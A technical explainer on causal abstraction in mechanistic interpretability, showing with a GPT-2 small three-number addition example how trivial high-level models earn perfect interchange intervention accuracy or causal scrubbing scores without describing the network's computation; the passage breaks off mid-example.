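# Trivial high-level causal models in interpretability: perfect alignment without explanation

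## How a causal model is tested against a neural network

Trivial high-level causal models are a problem in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which algorithm a trained neural network runs. Researchers often write a suspected algorithm as a small causal model. To test it, they change a value inside the network, make the matching change in the causal model, and count how often the two then give the same answer. A causal model is trivial when it gets a perfect score whatever the network computes between its input and its output, so it doesn't explain how the network works.

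The test is needed because someone with a network's weights can follow every multiplication from input to output and still not grasp the principles behind the network's behavior. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Causal Abstraction* and offer a theory of when a simple causal model counts as a faithful simplification of a complicated one. Scientists have applied the same theory to weather patterns, brains and batteries. It has also become standard in interpretability. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses it to grade methods for locating variables inside language models, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies it to how Llama, Meta's language model, reasons about cyclic concepts.

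### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule that computes its value from the values of other variables. Input variables are those that depend on no other variable in the model, and output variables are those that no other variable depends on. The rest are intermediate variables, which represent a hypothesis about how a task gets done.

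An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding the rule that normally determines it. All the other rules still apply. If a model computes A from the input and B from A, setting A to 5 changes B accordingly, but setting B to 5 doesn't affect A.

A neural network also satisfies this definition. Its variables are the activations of its neurons, and its weights determine the rules. We can compare the network with the suspected algorithm because both are causal models. The network is the low-level model, and the algorithm is the less detailed, high-level model.

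The example throughout is a small arithmetic task. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an early 12-layer language model from OpenAI, to add three numbers X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10. There are 1,000 possible inputs, and the fine-tuned network solves the task perfectly, but its accuracy doesn't reveal how it computes the sum. It might add X and Y first and then add Z, or it might carry all three numbers separately and sum them at the end.

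Pîslar and colleagues wrote these possibilities down as seven causal models. Each has a single intermediate variable, P, and they differ in what P holds:

- In M_X, P = X and the output is P + Y + Z. M_Y and M_Z do the same for the other two numbers. These models describe a layer at which no adding has happened yet.
- In M_XY, P = X + Y and the output is P + Z. M_YZ and M_XZ are the corresponding models for the other pairs. They describe a layer at which one addition is complete.
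- In M_XYZ, P = X + Y + Z and the output is simply P.

All seven models give the right sum on all 1,000 inputs, so comparing their answers with the network's cannot tell them apart. Pîslar and colleagues note that there are infinitely many other candidates, because one can always add useless steps to a working algorithm. Any evidence for one model over another has to come from inside the network.

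### Sites and alignments

To test M_XY, a researcher first has to propose which part of the network, called a site, represents P. A site may be a single neuron, a group of neurons, a whole layer, or a subspace of a layer's activations (a set of directions that each involve many neurons). An alignment matches every high-level variable with a site and includes a rule for translating the site's activations into a value of that variable. The comparison excludes parts of the network that have no counterpart in the high-level model.

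The task supplies the translation for the inputs and the output. The token "4" stands for the number 4, and the answer that the network ranks highest stands for the sum. The task supplies no translation for P, so Geiger and colleagues construct one from the two models. They run the network on an input, record the activations at the site, and label them with the value that P takes in the high-level model on the same input. Under M_XY, the activations recorded on (1, 2, 3) and on (2, 1, 9) both get the label 3.

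If two inputs leave the site in exactly the same state but give P different values in the high-level model, no consistent labeling exists and the proposed alignment fails. If a consistent labeling does exist, that by itself is weak evidence for the alignment, because the researcher stipulated the labels. The researcher still has to test whether the site affects the rest of the network as it would if the labels were right.

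### Swapping values between inputs

Researchers test a causal model against a network with an interchange intervention, which many papers call activation patching. It uses two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the network on the source and stores the activations at the site, then runs it on the base, replaces the site's activations with the stored ones, and lets the remaining layers finish. The same operation on the high-level model computes its output on the base with P set to the value it has on the source.

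If the base is (1, 2, 3), whose sum is 6, and the source is (4, 5, 7), whose sum is 16, the swap under M_X sets P to 4, and the output is 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. Under M_XY, it sets P to 4 + 5 = 9, and adding the base's Z gives 12. Under M_XYZ, it sets P to 16, which is also the output.

| Model | P, from the source | Added from the base | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| M_X | 4 | 2 + 3 | 9 |
| M_Y | 5 | 1 + 3 | 9 |
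| M_Z | 7 | 1 + 2 | 10 |
| M_XY | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| M_YZ | 12 | 1 | 13 |
| M_XZ | 11 | 2 | 13 |
| M_XYZ | 16 | nothing | 16 |

Models that give the same answer on every ordinary input now give different answers. If the network outputs 12 after the swap, that supports M_XY at this site. If it outputs 6, the swap has not changed the answer, and the site probably holds nothing the network uses for this sum. A single pair is weak evidence, though. M_X and M_Y both give 9 here because X and Y happen to differ by the same amount between base and source, and M_YZ and M_XZ both give 13 for the same reason. With 1,000 inputs there are a million ordered pairs of base and source, and a serious test uses a great many of them.

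The test takes the new value from a second input because activations that arise on a real input have a definite high-level meaning, given by the value the high-level model assigns to P on that input. If we wrote arbitrary numbers into the site instead, they would have no such meaning, and we couldn't say what answer should follow.

The swap also supports a stronger conclusion than probing, an older technique in which a researcher trains a small classifier to read a quantity off the activations. A probe can succeed on information that the network stores but never uses. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the three-number example, explains the difference. If the network matches M_XY on every pair, then the site holds X + Y in a form that the answer depends on. Since P in M_XY does not depend on Z, the match also shows that any information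 about Z at the site has no causal effect on the answer, though the site may well correlate with Z.

### Exact abstraction and the graded score

The ideal result of such experiments has a name, constructive abstraction. It requires separate parts of the network to play the causal roles of separate high-level variables under every matched intervention. Write N(b; i) for the complete state of the network on input b under intervention i, write H for the high-level model, and let τ be the translation from low-level to high-level that the alignment supplies. The condition is then

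τ( N(b; i) ) = H( τ(b); τ(i) )

for every input b and every intervention i that has a high-level counterpart. On the left, one intervenes on the network and translates the result. On the right, one translates the input and the intervention first and then intervenes on the high-level model. Both routes have to end in the same place.

On a small enough task, this can be checked exhaustively, as Geiger and colleagues do for hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources, one for each intermediate variable. A network whose weights they set by hand to follow the obvious algorithm passes every test.

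Trained networks seldom pass so cleanly, and under the exact definition a single failed swap is enough to refute the high-level model. Researchers therefore report the share of swaps that succeed. This is interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. For a set D of base and source pairs (b, s), a high-level variable P and its site S,

IIA = (1 / |D|) × Σ 1[ N_out(b; S ← s) = H_out(b; P ← s) ]

The sum runs over all pairs in D, the arrow means "set to its value on the source", and the subscript "out" denotes the final answer. The bracket equals 1 if the two answers agree and 0 otherwise. If the network gives the same answer as M_XY on 900 of 1,000 pairs, M_XY has an IIA of 90% at that site.

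IIA is the graded version of constructive abstraction, but it compares only final outputs. The exact equation compares the whole translated state, so in a model with several intermediate variables it also checks that a change to one of them spreads correctly to the others. When the base and source inputs are the same, the swap changes nothing and, as Geiger and colleagues observe, IIA reduces to ordinary input-output accuracy. When the inputs differ, IIA tests more than accuracy. A post from the Stanford AI Lab stresses that a network can have perfect behavioral accuracy and still fall short on IIA, because it has found a good solution that differs from the one in the high-level model.

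An IIA score is harder to interpret than the formula suggests. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) argue in *PLOT* that a high IIA supports the proposed match on the tested pairs but does not by itself establish an exact or constructive abstraction. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) adds that an overall percentage does not show which inputs fail. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether a model that succeeds on 70% of swaps is mostly right or could be a completely misleading explanation. These concerns are about imperfect scores or untested pairs, so they would largely disappear if IIA were 100% over all possible pairs.

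Muratore and Mathis (2026) observe in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that IIA uses only the high-level model's answer under the intervention. The model's variables, rules and causal graph never enter the formula. Their method therefore lets a researcher declare the expected answers directly, without writing the algorithm. This is a problem for anyone who wants the algorithm, because IIA has no term that raises a high-level model's score for describing more of the computation or lowers it for describing less.

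### Finding the site by optimization

Researchers must first find a site, and individual neurons are often the wrong unit. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a toy network that computes the logical AND of two inputs, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The network's weights rotate the pair of inputs by 20 degrees, so each of its two hidden neurons holds a mixture of both. The network then adds the two neurons and outputs "true" if the total exceeds 1.8. It is correct on all four possible inputs.

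Suppose a researcher matches the first neuron with the first input, and swaps its value from the source (true, true) into the base (false, true). In the high-level model both values are now true, so the answer should be "true". In the network the first neuron goes from −0.34 to 0.60 while the other stays at 0.94. The total is 1.54, and the network answers "false". The swap fails because the network implements the algorithm along directions that don't line up with single neurons. If the researcher first rotates the activations back by 20 degrees, each coordinate holds exactly one of the inputs, and every swap gives the answer the high-level model predicts.

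Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions automatically. It rotates a layer's activations, overwrites a fixed number of the rotated coordinates with their values from the source, rotates back, and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation, with the network and the high-level model frozen, to bring the network's outputs after the swap as close as possible to the high-level model's.

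The procedure uses the high-level model's answers twice, first as targets to guide the search for a site and then to compute the site's IIA. Muratore and Mathis restrict the search to linear maps, on the ground that a successful match shows less when the alignment is non-linear and more flexible.

In the addition task, Pîslar and colleagues ran DAS for each of their causal models at each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers. They used subspaces of 64, 128 or 256 dimensions in the residual stream, the vector of 768 numbers per token that each layer reads and updates. One model, M_XYZ, scored 100% at every layer. By the measure the field relies on, M_XYZ is therefore the best account of the network at every layer, including the early ones, which have only just received the numbers to be added. But M_XYZ contains almost no description of what happens between input and output, so it is unclear what a score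 of 100% shows.

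## High-level models that score perfectly without describing the computation

M_XYZ is one of several kinds of high-level model that reach an IIA of 100% on almost any network. Philosophers met a related difficulty when they asked what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to carry out a computation. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025), early answers required only some mapping from the system's states to the computation's states under which the steps of the two match. A series of "triviality arguments" then convinced many philosophers that this requirement was too weak. Those arguments concern the mapping, whereas the problem in this section lies in the high-level model and remains even when the mapping is as simple as "this variable is that whole layer".

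The definition of abstraction allows such models because it neither limits how many of the detailed model's distinctions a researcher may ignore nor requires ignoring any.

Unless noted otherwise, the derivations below assume that the network performs its task perfectly, as the fine-tuned GPT-2 small does, and that the high-level model's ordinary answers are also right. f(x) denotes the right answer on input x. The same constructions work for a network that makes mistakes if f(x) instead denotes the network's answer.

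### No intermediate variable

The shortest high-level model of the addition task has three inputs, one output and the rule O = X + Y + Z. All seven models of the task turn into this one if we delete P and connect the inputs directly to the output. Geiger and colleagues call this pattern a two-variable chain because, when the inputs are treated as one variable, a single arrow leads from input to output.

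With no P to swap, a researcher can intervene only on the input, and setting the base's input to the source's input means running the network on the source. The bracket in the IIA formula becomes 1[N_out(s) = f(s)], so IIA is the network's ordinary accuracy, the share of inputs it answers correctly. The fine-tuned network scores 100%, and so would a network that had memorized a table of 1,000 answers instead of adding.

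A high-level model with internal structure may also be tested only on its outputs. LIME, a popular explanation method, fits a simple model such as a decision tree to a network's outputs near one input. Its fidelity measure is the average distance between the tree's outputs and the network's in that neighborhood. Because this measure compares only outputs, a tree can score perfectly even if its branches misrepresent how the network decides. As Geiger and colleagues note, LIME gives the same explanation for two networks that behave identically but differ internally, and its proponents present this as a benefit.

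Two-variable chains can be useful. CEBaB, a benchmark built on restaurant reviews, starts from a large causal model that includes a diner's experience of the food, service, noise and ambiance, the text of the review, and a neural network that predicts a star rating from the text. If we keep only food quality and the predicted rating, one rule remains, which gives the effect of food quality on the rating. This rule is a causal fact about the network's behavior that someone auditing the network might want, but it doesn't describe the layers in between.

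### Copies of the output and copies of the input

M_XYZ does have an intermediate variable, but its P already holds the answer. To see why it scores perfectly, take any high-level model in which P is computed from the whole input, P = h(x), and the output is computed from P alone, g(P). Since the model's ordinary answers are right, g(h(x)) = f(x). After a swap, the high-level output is

H_out(b; P ← s) = g(h(s)) = f(s).

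The base has dropped out. Whatever the base was, the high-level model gives the right answer for the source.

Now align P with a site S through which all influence from input to output passes. The network's answer is then some function r of the state of that site, where r stands for all the later layers, and a swap gives

N_out(b; S ← s) = r(S(s)) = N_out(s) = f(s).

The two sides agree on every pair, so IIA is 100%. The derivation uses the network's accuracy and the position of the site, but not what h, g or r compute.

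In M_XYZ, h does all the adding and g does none. We can just as well let P be a copy of the entire input, so that h does nothing and g does all the adding, or stop anywhere in between. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 7), the results are:

| P holds | Possible values of P | P, from the source | Additions left for the output rule | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y and Z separately | 1,000 | (4, 5, 7) | two | 16 |
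| X + Y, and Z separately | 190 | (9, 7) | one | 16 |
| X + Y + Z | 28 | 16 | none | 16 |

The same agreement holds for all million pairs. The top row describes a network that has only stored the numbers, and the bottom row describes one that has finished the task. No interchange intervention on P can distinguish these opposite hypotheses about a layer.

The exact condition for constructive abstraction is slightly stricter than IIA here, because it requires a consistent labeling of the site's states. If a late layer ended up in exactly the same state on (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1), the site could not hold a copy of the input, and the model in the top row would fail. This rarely happens, because activations are real numbers that seldom coincide exactly. The model in the bottom row can't fail this way, because if two inputs leave the site in the same state, the network gives them the same answer,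 and so they have the same sum.

Researchers already study the condition on the site as causal mediation. A layer completely mediates the effect of the input if the effect through the layer equals the total effect. Geiger and colleagues show that this is equivalent to a three-variable chain in which the input affects the layer, the layer affects the output, and the input does not affect the output directly. In a transformer such as GPT-2, the residual stream at one layer, taken over all tokens, always meets this condition because the later layers receive no other input. A perfect score for M_XYZ at such a site therefore reflects only how the architecture connects its layers.

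M_XYZ can fail at a narrower site, such as the residual stream at only the final token, the "=" sign. Before the first layer, that token's vector is the same for every input, so swapping it doesn't change the network's answer, and M_XYZ is wrong whenever the base and source have different sums. If the network's answer is computed from that token's vector after the last layer, M_XYZ is correct at that point for every pair. The depth at which the score rises would show when information about the sum reaches the "=" sign. M_XYZ is trivial only when it is aligned with a site that all the information passes through.

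### The scores at each layer of GPT-2 small

Pîslar and colleagues used nearly that kind of site. They had DAS search the residual stream at all six tokens of prompts of the form "X+Y+Z=" together, a space of 6 × 768 = 4,608 dimensions. Each search used 256,000 training examples. Subspace size made little difference, and the scores they report in detail are for 256 dimensions.

M_X, M_Y and M_Z, the models in which P is a single number, fit well up to layer 4. Their scores then change gradually until layer 11. Apart from M_XYZ, M_XY and M_Z fit best between these layers, but neither fits fully. M_XY fits better than M_YZ and M_XZ, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so it has access to X but not Z when it processes Y. At layer 11, none of these six models fits, while M_XYZ still scores 100%.

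Pîslar and colleagues conclude that the network has not started adding in the early layers, has finished by layer 11, and is in different states for different inputs in the layers between. The score of M_XYZ contributes to none of these conclusions, because it is the same before the network has added anything as after it has added everything. They call M_XYZ the trivial model, describe it as "completely a black box", and keep it as a fallback for inputs that no other model explains. They do infer from its score that a 256-dimensional subspace is enough to carry the effect of the input on the output.

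Some of these perfect scores are guaranteed whatever the network's weights are. The task has 1,000 inputs, so each layer has at most 1,000 different states, and the differences between them span at most 999 dimensions. If a site contains those dimensions, swapping it turns the base's state into the source's state, so M_XYZ has to score 100%. A site of 256 dimensions doesn't guarantee this in the middle layers, so the result there is a finding about the network, though a small one. Before the first layer, 27 dimensions are enough, because only the three number tokens vary and the differences among each token's ten possible vectors span at most nine dimensions.

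Their second task shows that the guarantee can easily cover an entire experiment. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to evaluate 64 short Boolean expressions, and their candidate models again include one whose P is the final answer. The differences among 64 states span at most 63 dimensions, and the search is over 256-dimensional subspaces, so every layer must have a site that gives this model a perfect score.

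The scores of the other six addition models can also be misleading. Suppose a site holds X and Y separately rather than their sum. Swapping that site gives the network the source's X and Y with the base's Z, so the network gives the same answer as M_XY. A high score for M_XY therefore does not show that the network has added X and Y. Before the first layer, all seven models score 100%, because for each model a researcher can swap the tokens of the numbers that P depends on.

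Scores are informative when they fall. When M_X stops fitting, the search no longer finds a subspace that carries X alone, which suggests that the network has mixed X with something else. The evidence that the sum is complete at layer 11 is that the other six models fail there. This evidence is also limited, since a failed search shows only that gradient descent found no suitable linear subspace of the sizes tried. In the Boolean task, the models' scores begin to differ only at layer 10, so for most of the network's depth the comparison gives little reason to prefer one model over another.

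### Variables that make no difference

A high-level model can also score perfectly because its intermediate variable does nothing. Let P be a constant, say 7 on every input, and let the output rule be X + Y + Z as before. Setting P to its value on the source sets it to 7, which it already was, and the high-level output remains f(b), the right answer for the base. The same holds if P varies but the output rule ignores it. P could record whether X is a prime number, for example, while the output is still X + Y + Z. In both cases

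H_out(b; P ← s) = f(b)

for every source.

The network agrees on all pairs if P is aligned with an inert site, one where a swap never changes the answer. These models fail at a site that does affect the answer, because a swap there can change the network's output but not theirs. Inert sites are easy to find. One example is a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero. If a language model's answer is taken from the last token, its last layer's outputs at the earlier tokens are also inert.

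In the addition task, such sites exist at every layer for any weights, so a search for one can always succeed. A layer's states on the 1,000 inputs differ in at most 999 dimensions, and the residual stream over six tokens has 4,608, so the state is identical on all inputs in at least 3,609 dimensions. If a researcher aligns the constant P with any 256 of these, every swap replaces a value with the same value, and IIA equals the network's accuracy.

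The prime-number model is more misleading than the constant because it looks like a discovery. It can pass even the exact test for constructive abstraction. P can be aligned with the last layer's activations at the first token, which holds X. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so these activations depend only on X, and each state has a definite label, "prime" or "not prime". No later computation uses them, so swapping them changes the label in the network and the value of P in the high-level model in the same way, without changing the answer in either. The exact equation therefore holds, even though the network may never have distinguished primes from other numbers.

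A perfect score here supports only the conclusion that swapping this site's values between inputs leaves the answers unchanged. The site may still be useful. Geiger and colleagues point out that activation steering, which changes a network's behavior by pushing its activations in a chosen direction, may target a part of the network whose value is the same on every possible input. An interchange intervention there never has an effect, because it can only insert values that real inputs produce. Steering can insert other values, which may change the answer. A site can also appear to have no effect because the network stores the same information elsewhere and uses that copy when a researcher swaps only one of the two.

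### Merging everything and merging nothing

All the models so far at least get the task right. One can go further and merge every variable into a single variable, and every value of that variable into a single value, written *. The translation τ then sends every state of the network to *, and the exact equation becomes

τ( N(b; i) ) = * = H( τ(b); τ(i) ).

The perfect alignment holds for every input and intervention on any network, including one with random weights, so it doesn't even show that the network can do the task.

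In *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models*, Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2022) found this model as a solution to an optimization problem. They wanted an algorithm to learn simplified versions of causal models, and their running example links environmental stress, smoking and lung cancer. An obvious goal is to minimize the abstraction error, which is the largest gap any intervention can produce between the two routes of the exact equation. If the algorithm can choose the simplified model as well as the translation, it can merge stress, smoking and cancer into one variable with one value, which gives the lowest possible error, zero.

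IIA as researchers normally use it prevents the full collapse, because the task fixes how to translate the network's output. This protection fails if they describe the output too coarsely. Suppose a high-level model of the addition task has only two outputs, "at most 30" and "more than 30". Every correct sum lies between 3 and 30, so the model always outputs "at most 30", whatever P holds and whatever one swaps. A network that always answered 17 would match it on all million pairs.

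At the opposite extreme, nothing is merged. The high-level model is the network itself, with all its neurons and weights, and each neuron is matched with its own copy. Any intervention has the same effect on both, so their outputs always agree and IIA is 100%, again for any network, whether accurate or not. Zennaro and colleagues list such identity mappings as the other useless optimum of their problem. They add a penalty for lost information, which penalizes the collapsed model but not an identical copy.

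Geiger and colleagues prove that any reversible re-description of a causal model, which they call a bijective translation, satisfies the exact equation, so the copy need not look identical to the original. For the toy network that computes logical AND, rotating the coordinates by 20 degrees makes the description much easier to read, but the equation does not measure readability, and a rotation by any other angle is equally exact.

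A layered network also permits a high-level model between the copy and the chain with one intermediate variable. It has one variable per layer, holding that layer's complete state over all tokens, and its rules are the network's own layers. For GPT-2 small, this model has 12 intermediate variables, all of which vary and affect the answer, and it passes every swap. Its diagram shows that the layers run in order, which was already clear from the architecture. The rest of its content is in its rules, which are the network's weights. Unlike M_XYZ, which leaves out the computation, the copy includes all of it, so the objection to the copy is that it simplifies nothing.

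### One-node hypotheses in causal scrubbing

A test other than IIA, such as causal scrubbing, might reject these high-level models. Causal scrubbing also takes activations from other inputs, but it uses the high-level model differently. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced it as a systematic check on interpretability hypotheses. A hypothesis consists of a graph of the network's computation, a simpler graph that interprets it, and a correspondence between the nodes of the two.

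Causal scrubbing makes only replacements that should leave the high-level model's output unchanged, whereas an interchange intervention usually changes it. If a node supposedly represents "X is greater than 3", the algorithm replaces its activation with one from a random input for which that statement has the same truth value. If a node supposedly doesn't matter, the replacement comes from any random input. The algorithm works backwards from the network's output and makes as many replacements as the hypothesis permits. The score is the share of the network's performance that remains.

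The smallest hypothesis treats the whole network as one node that turns the input into the output. The format permits this, since researchers may group many operations into a single node. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. It draws an input x and starts at the output node, whose only parent is the input.
2. It looks for a random input that agrees with x on the value of that parent. The value of the input node is the entire input, so only x itself agrees.
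3. It runs the network on x.

No activation has changed, and the network performs exactly as before. The one-node hypothesis passes with 100% of performance recovered, on any network.

Adding an intermediate node does not help if the node only copies the input or the output. If it copies the whole input, the only input that agrees with x is again x itself, so the algorithm replaces nothing. If it holds the final sum, the algorithm makes replacements that do not change the answer. For an input whose sum is 16, it may take the layer's state from any of the 75 inputs with that sum, and an accurate network answers 16 on all of them. A high-level model that exactly copies the network also passes, because it treats every detail of every activation as important and so permits hardly any replacement.

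Redwood Research describes a hypothesis as an "intervention blacklist", a list of the replacements that the algorithm must not make. The test checks only what a researcher declares irrelevant, so a hypothesis that declares nothing irrelevant scores perfectly without being tested. In a comment under the post, a reader calls "everything matters" the null hypothesis, the state of knowing nothing about a model.

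The scores in the post fit this account. Redwood Research studied a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. One hypothesis named the three attention heads that pass the important information to the output and gave details about what two of them depend on. It recovered 88% of performance, on a scale where 100% is the original network's loss and 0% is the loss after randomly shuffling the labels. A version with details about the third head instead recovered 84%. The most informative version, which included both sets of details, recovered 72%. The one-node hypothesis, which contains no details, would have recovered 100%.

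In a second study, on how a two-layer model continues repeated sequences, the first hypothesis recovered only 35%. The researchers raised this to 86%, largely by letting information flow along paths the first hypothesis had ruled out. Some of those paths are part of the mechanism, so the revised hypothesis is probably closer to the truth. But allowing more paths also limits the replacements the algorithm can make, so a researcher who kept adding paths would eventually reach 100% without learning anything more.

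Causal scrubbing was not designed to prevent a high-level model from scoring perfectly without describing the computation. Redwood Research recommends starting from a broad hypothesis that fits the network's behavior and making it more specific while watching the score. It also warns that the method may fail to reject a hypothesis that is false or incomplete in important ways. Geiger and colleagues add that the algorithm uses the high-level model only to choose which inputs to sample from. Because the algorithm never intervenes on that model, a good score does not establish that changing one of the model's variables corresponds to a particular change in the network.

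## Why a coarser model keeps a perfect score

Researchers can derive M_XYZ and several of the other trivial models by starting from a detailed, correct high-level model and removing one detail at a time. If the detailed model matches the network exactly, most ways of removing detail preserve the match.

Suppose a network has added X and Y by some middle layer and still carries Z separately. A high-level model describes this with two intermediate variables, P = X + Y and Q = Z, and outputs P + Q. Suppose also that P and Q have separate sites in the network and that this model is a constructive abstraction of the network.

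### Three ways to remove detail

Geiger and colleagues distinguish three operations that coarsen a causal model:

- Dropping a variable removes it and connects the variables it depended on directly to the variables that depended on it. They call this marginalization.
- Merging variables replaces several variables with one, whose value lists all of theirs.
- Merging values keeps the variable but treats some of its values as the same.

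Three such steps take the two-part model to M_XYZ and then to a model with no intermediate variable:

| Operation | Intermediate variables | Possible values | Output rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | X + Y, and Z | 19 and 10 | add the two variables |
| Merge the two variables | the pair (X + Y, Z) | 190 | add the two parts |
| Merge pairs with the same total | X + Y + Z | 28 | copy the variable |
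| Drop the variable | none | none | add the three inputs |

If we drop Q at the start instead, we get M_XY, so M_XY is also a coarsening of the two-part model.

Geiger and colleagues prove that any alignment between a network and an algorithm can be split into dropping variables, merging variables and merging values. In their hand-built network for hierarchical equality, the alignment drops every hidden neuron after the first hidden layer. It then merges the eight neurons of that layer into two groups of four, and merges each group's activations into "true" and "false". Coarsening the algorithm further repeats these operations, and the definition doesn't specify a stopping point.

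### Why dropping and merging variables preserve the match

The match survives because abstraction relations compose. Let τ₁ translate the network N into a finer model H₁, and let τ₂ translate H₁ into a coarser model H₂. If both translations are exact, then

τ₁( N(b; i) ) = H₁( τ₁(b); τ₁(i) )

τ₂( H₁(c; j) ) = H₂( τ₂(c); τ₂(j) )

for all inputs b and c and all interventions i and j that have a counterpart at the higher level. Now apply τ₂ to both sides of the equation for N, and use the equation for H₁ with c = τ₁(b) and j = τ₁(i):

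τ₂( τ₁( N(b; i) ) ) = τ₂( H₁( τ₁(b); τ₁(i) ) ) = H₂( τ₂(τ₁(b)); τ₂(τ₁(i)) ).

This is the exact condition for N and H₂ under the combined translation. Establishing it requires no new experiment on the network, only a check of the step from H₁ to H₂.

Lorenz and Tull (2026) prove in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* that a broad family of abstraction relations composes in this way. The family includes constructive abstraction and interchange abstraction, a weaker relation restricted to the site states that real inputs produce. The argument therefore covers the swaps researchers actually run.

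Dropping a variable is always exact. We can't intervene on Q in a model that lacks it, so in the finer model Q always has the value its rule gives, and we can replace Q with that rule. M_XY has the output rule P + Z, which equals P + Q as long as Q = Z, and no intervention in M_XY changes that equality.

Merging variables is exact for a similar reason. Setting the pair to (9, 7) in the coarser model is the same as setting P to 9 and Q to 7 in the finer one, so every intervention on the merged variable is already possible there. But merging can create a loop. If A affects B and B affects C, merging A with C gives a variable that both affects B and depends on it. Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, exclude such merges, while Geiger and colleagues allow models with loops.

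We can start from an exact copy of the network instead of a correct algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also counts such a copy as a valid but "not very useful" interpretation. Dropping every hidden neuron from the copy leaves the two-variable chain.

### When values can be merged

Merging values can break the match. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, warn against clustering variables X, Y and Z into a variable X + Y + Z if settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes. In the addition task, settings with the same sum have the same correct answer, so this merge preserves the match and M_XYZ passes.

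Xia and Bareinboim give a case where the merge fails. In their simplified model of diet and heart disease, two forms of cholesterol, LDL and HDL, are each either high or low. The probability of heart disease is 90% if LDL is high and HDL is low, and 10% if LDL is low and HDL is high. Adding the two into "total cholesterol" gives both states the same value, so no high-level model can give a single correct probability of heart disease for setting total cholesterol to that value. Taking the difference between LDL and HDL works, because it merges only the state where both are high with the state where both are low, and the probability is 10% in each.

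They call the general requirement the abstract invariance condition. Let F(v, u) be the result of applying every rule of the detailed model once to a state v, given background factors u. The condition is that for all states v and v′ and every u,

if τ(v) = τ(v′), then τ( F(v, u) ) = τ( F(v′, u) ).

Values that we merge must have downstream effects that are the same after translation. Xia and Bareinboim prove that an exact high-level model exists if and only if the detailed model, or one with identical causal behavior, satisfies this condition.

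The condition is easy to overlook. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the three operations with a small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers. Its hidden neurons are

- Y₁ = max(0, X₁ − X₂)
- Y₂ = max(0, X₂ − X₁)
- Y₃ = X₁ + X₂

and its output is half their sum. They drop Y₃, merge Y₁ and Y₂ into a pair, and then merge the pair's values into a single bit that records whether X₁ is at least as large as X₂. The final model outputs X₁ if the bit is 1 and X₂ otherwise.

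They present every step as exact, but a swap shows that the merge of values is not. With (3, 1) as the base and (10, 2) as the source, the source pair is (8, 0), so the network outputs (8 + 0 + 3 + 1) / 2 = 6 after the swap. In the final model, the bit is 1 on both inputs, so the output stays at 3. The pairs (8, 0) and (2, 0) share a bit but have different effects on the output. Merging only pairs with the same sum would have been exact, because the pair affects the output only through its sum, which is the distance between X₁ and X₂.

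Interchange interventions can expose this kind of error, and IIA largely tests whether the abstract invariance condition holds at a site. The alignment for M_XY gives the site's states on (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 9) the same label, so M_XY correctly predicts the result of swapping each state into the same base only if both have the same effect on that base. If M_XYZ is aligned to a site that all the information passes through, states with the same label always lead an accurate network to the same answer, so the swaps can't expose this kind of error.

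The condition also limits merging. In M_XYZ, different values of P lead to different answers, so we can't merge them as long as the output keeps all its values. Merging can therefore remove all the information in a variable except the answer.

### Projected abstractions

In practice, researchers often can't check the abstract invariance condition, and summaries that discard a lot of data are likely to violate it. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) proposes projected abstractions for such cases, which treat an intervention on a merged value as a random choice among the detailed interventions it could stand for.

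Their example has two insurance companies and three plans. Insurers approve claims with probability 90% under plan 1, 10% under plan 2 and 90% under plan 3. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap, and a data scientist merges them into one value, "cheap". The effect of giving someone a cheap plan is then ambiguous. Among customers with cheap plans, 80% of the first company's have plan 1, compared with 20% of the second company's. A projected abstraction uses these shares as weights:

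- First company: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74
- Second company: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

The answer now depends on the company even after we fix the plan as "cheap". In the detailed model the company affects approval only through the plan, but the coarser model needs an extra arrow from company to approval. Xia and Bareinboim prove that a model built this way agrees with the detailed one on every causal question one can ask in the coarser terms. In an experiment with colored images of digits, a neural model without the extra arrow could not learn the right effect, while the error of a model with it fell with more samples.

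After this repair, the two models agree on probabilities averaged over the details that the coarser one ignores, and an intervention in the coarser model no longer corresponds to a single intervention in the detailed one. IIA compares individual answers, so it can still penalize a bad merge of values that a score comparing only these averages could miss.

### Fewer interventions and fewer tests

Coarsening can also turn a failure into a success. Beckers and Halpern describe a grid of 100 × 100 pixels, each black or white. A high-level model has two variables, the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. Each count runs from 0 to 5,000. The two halves share the 2,500 pixels of the upper left quarter.

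They apply a test called strong abstraction, which requires every intervention on the high-level model to have a counterpart in the detailed one. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) restates the same requirement for neural networks and algorithms. The model with two counts fails it:

1. Setting the upper count alone should leave the left count free to take any value from 0 to 5,000.
2. To fix the upper count, we have to fix all 5,000 pixels in the upper half, including the shared quarter.
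3. If a of the shared pixels are black, the left count can only lie between a and a + 2,500.

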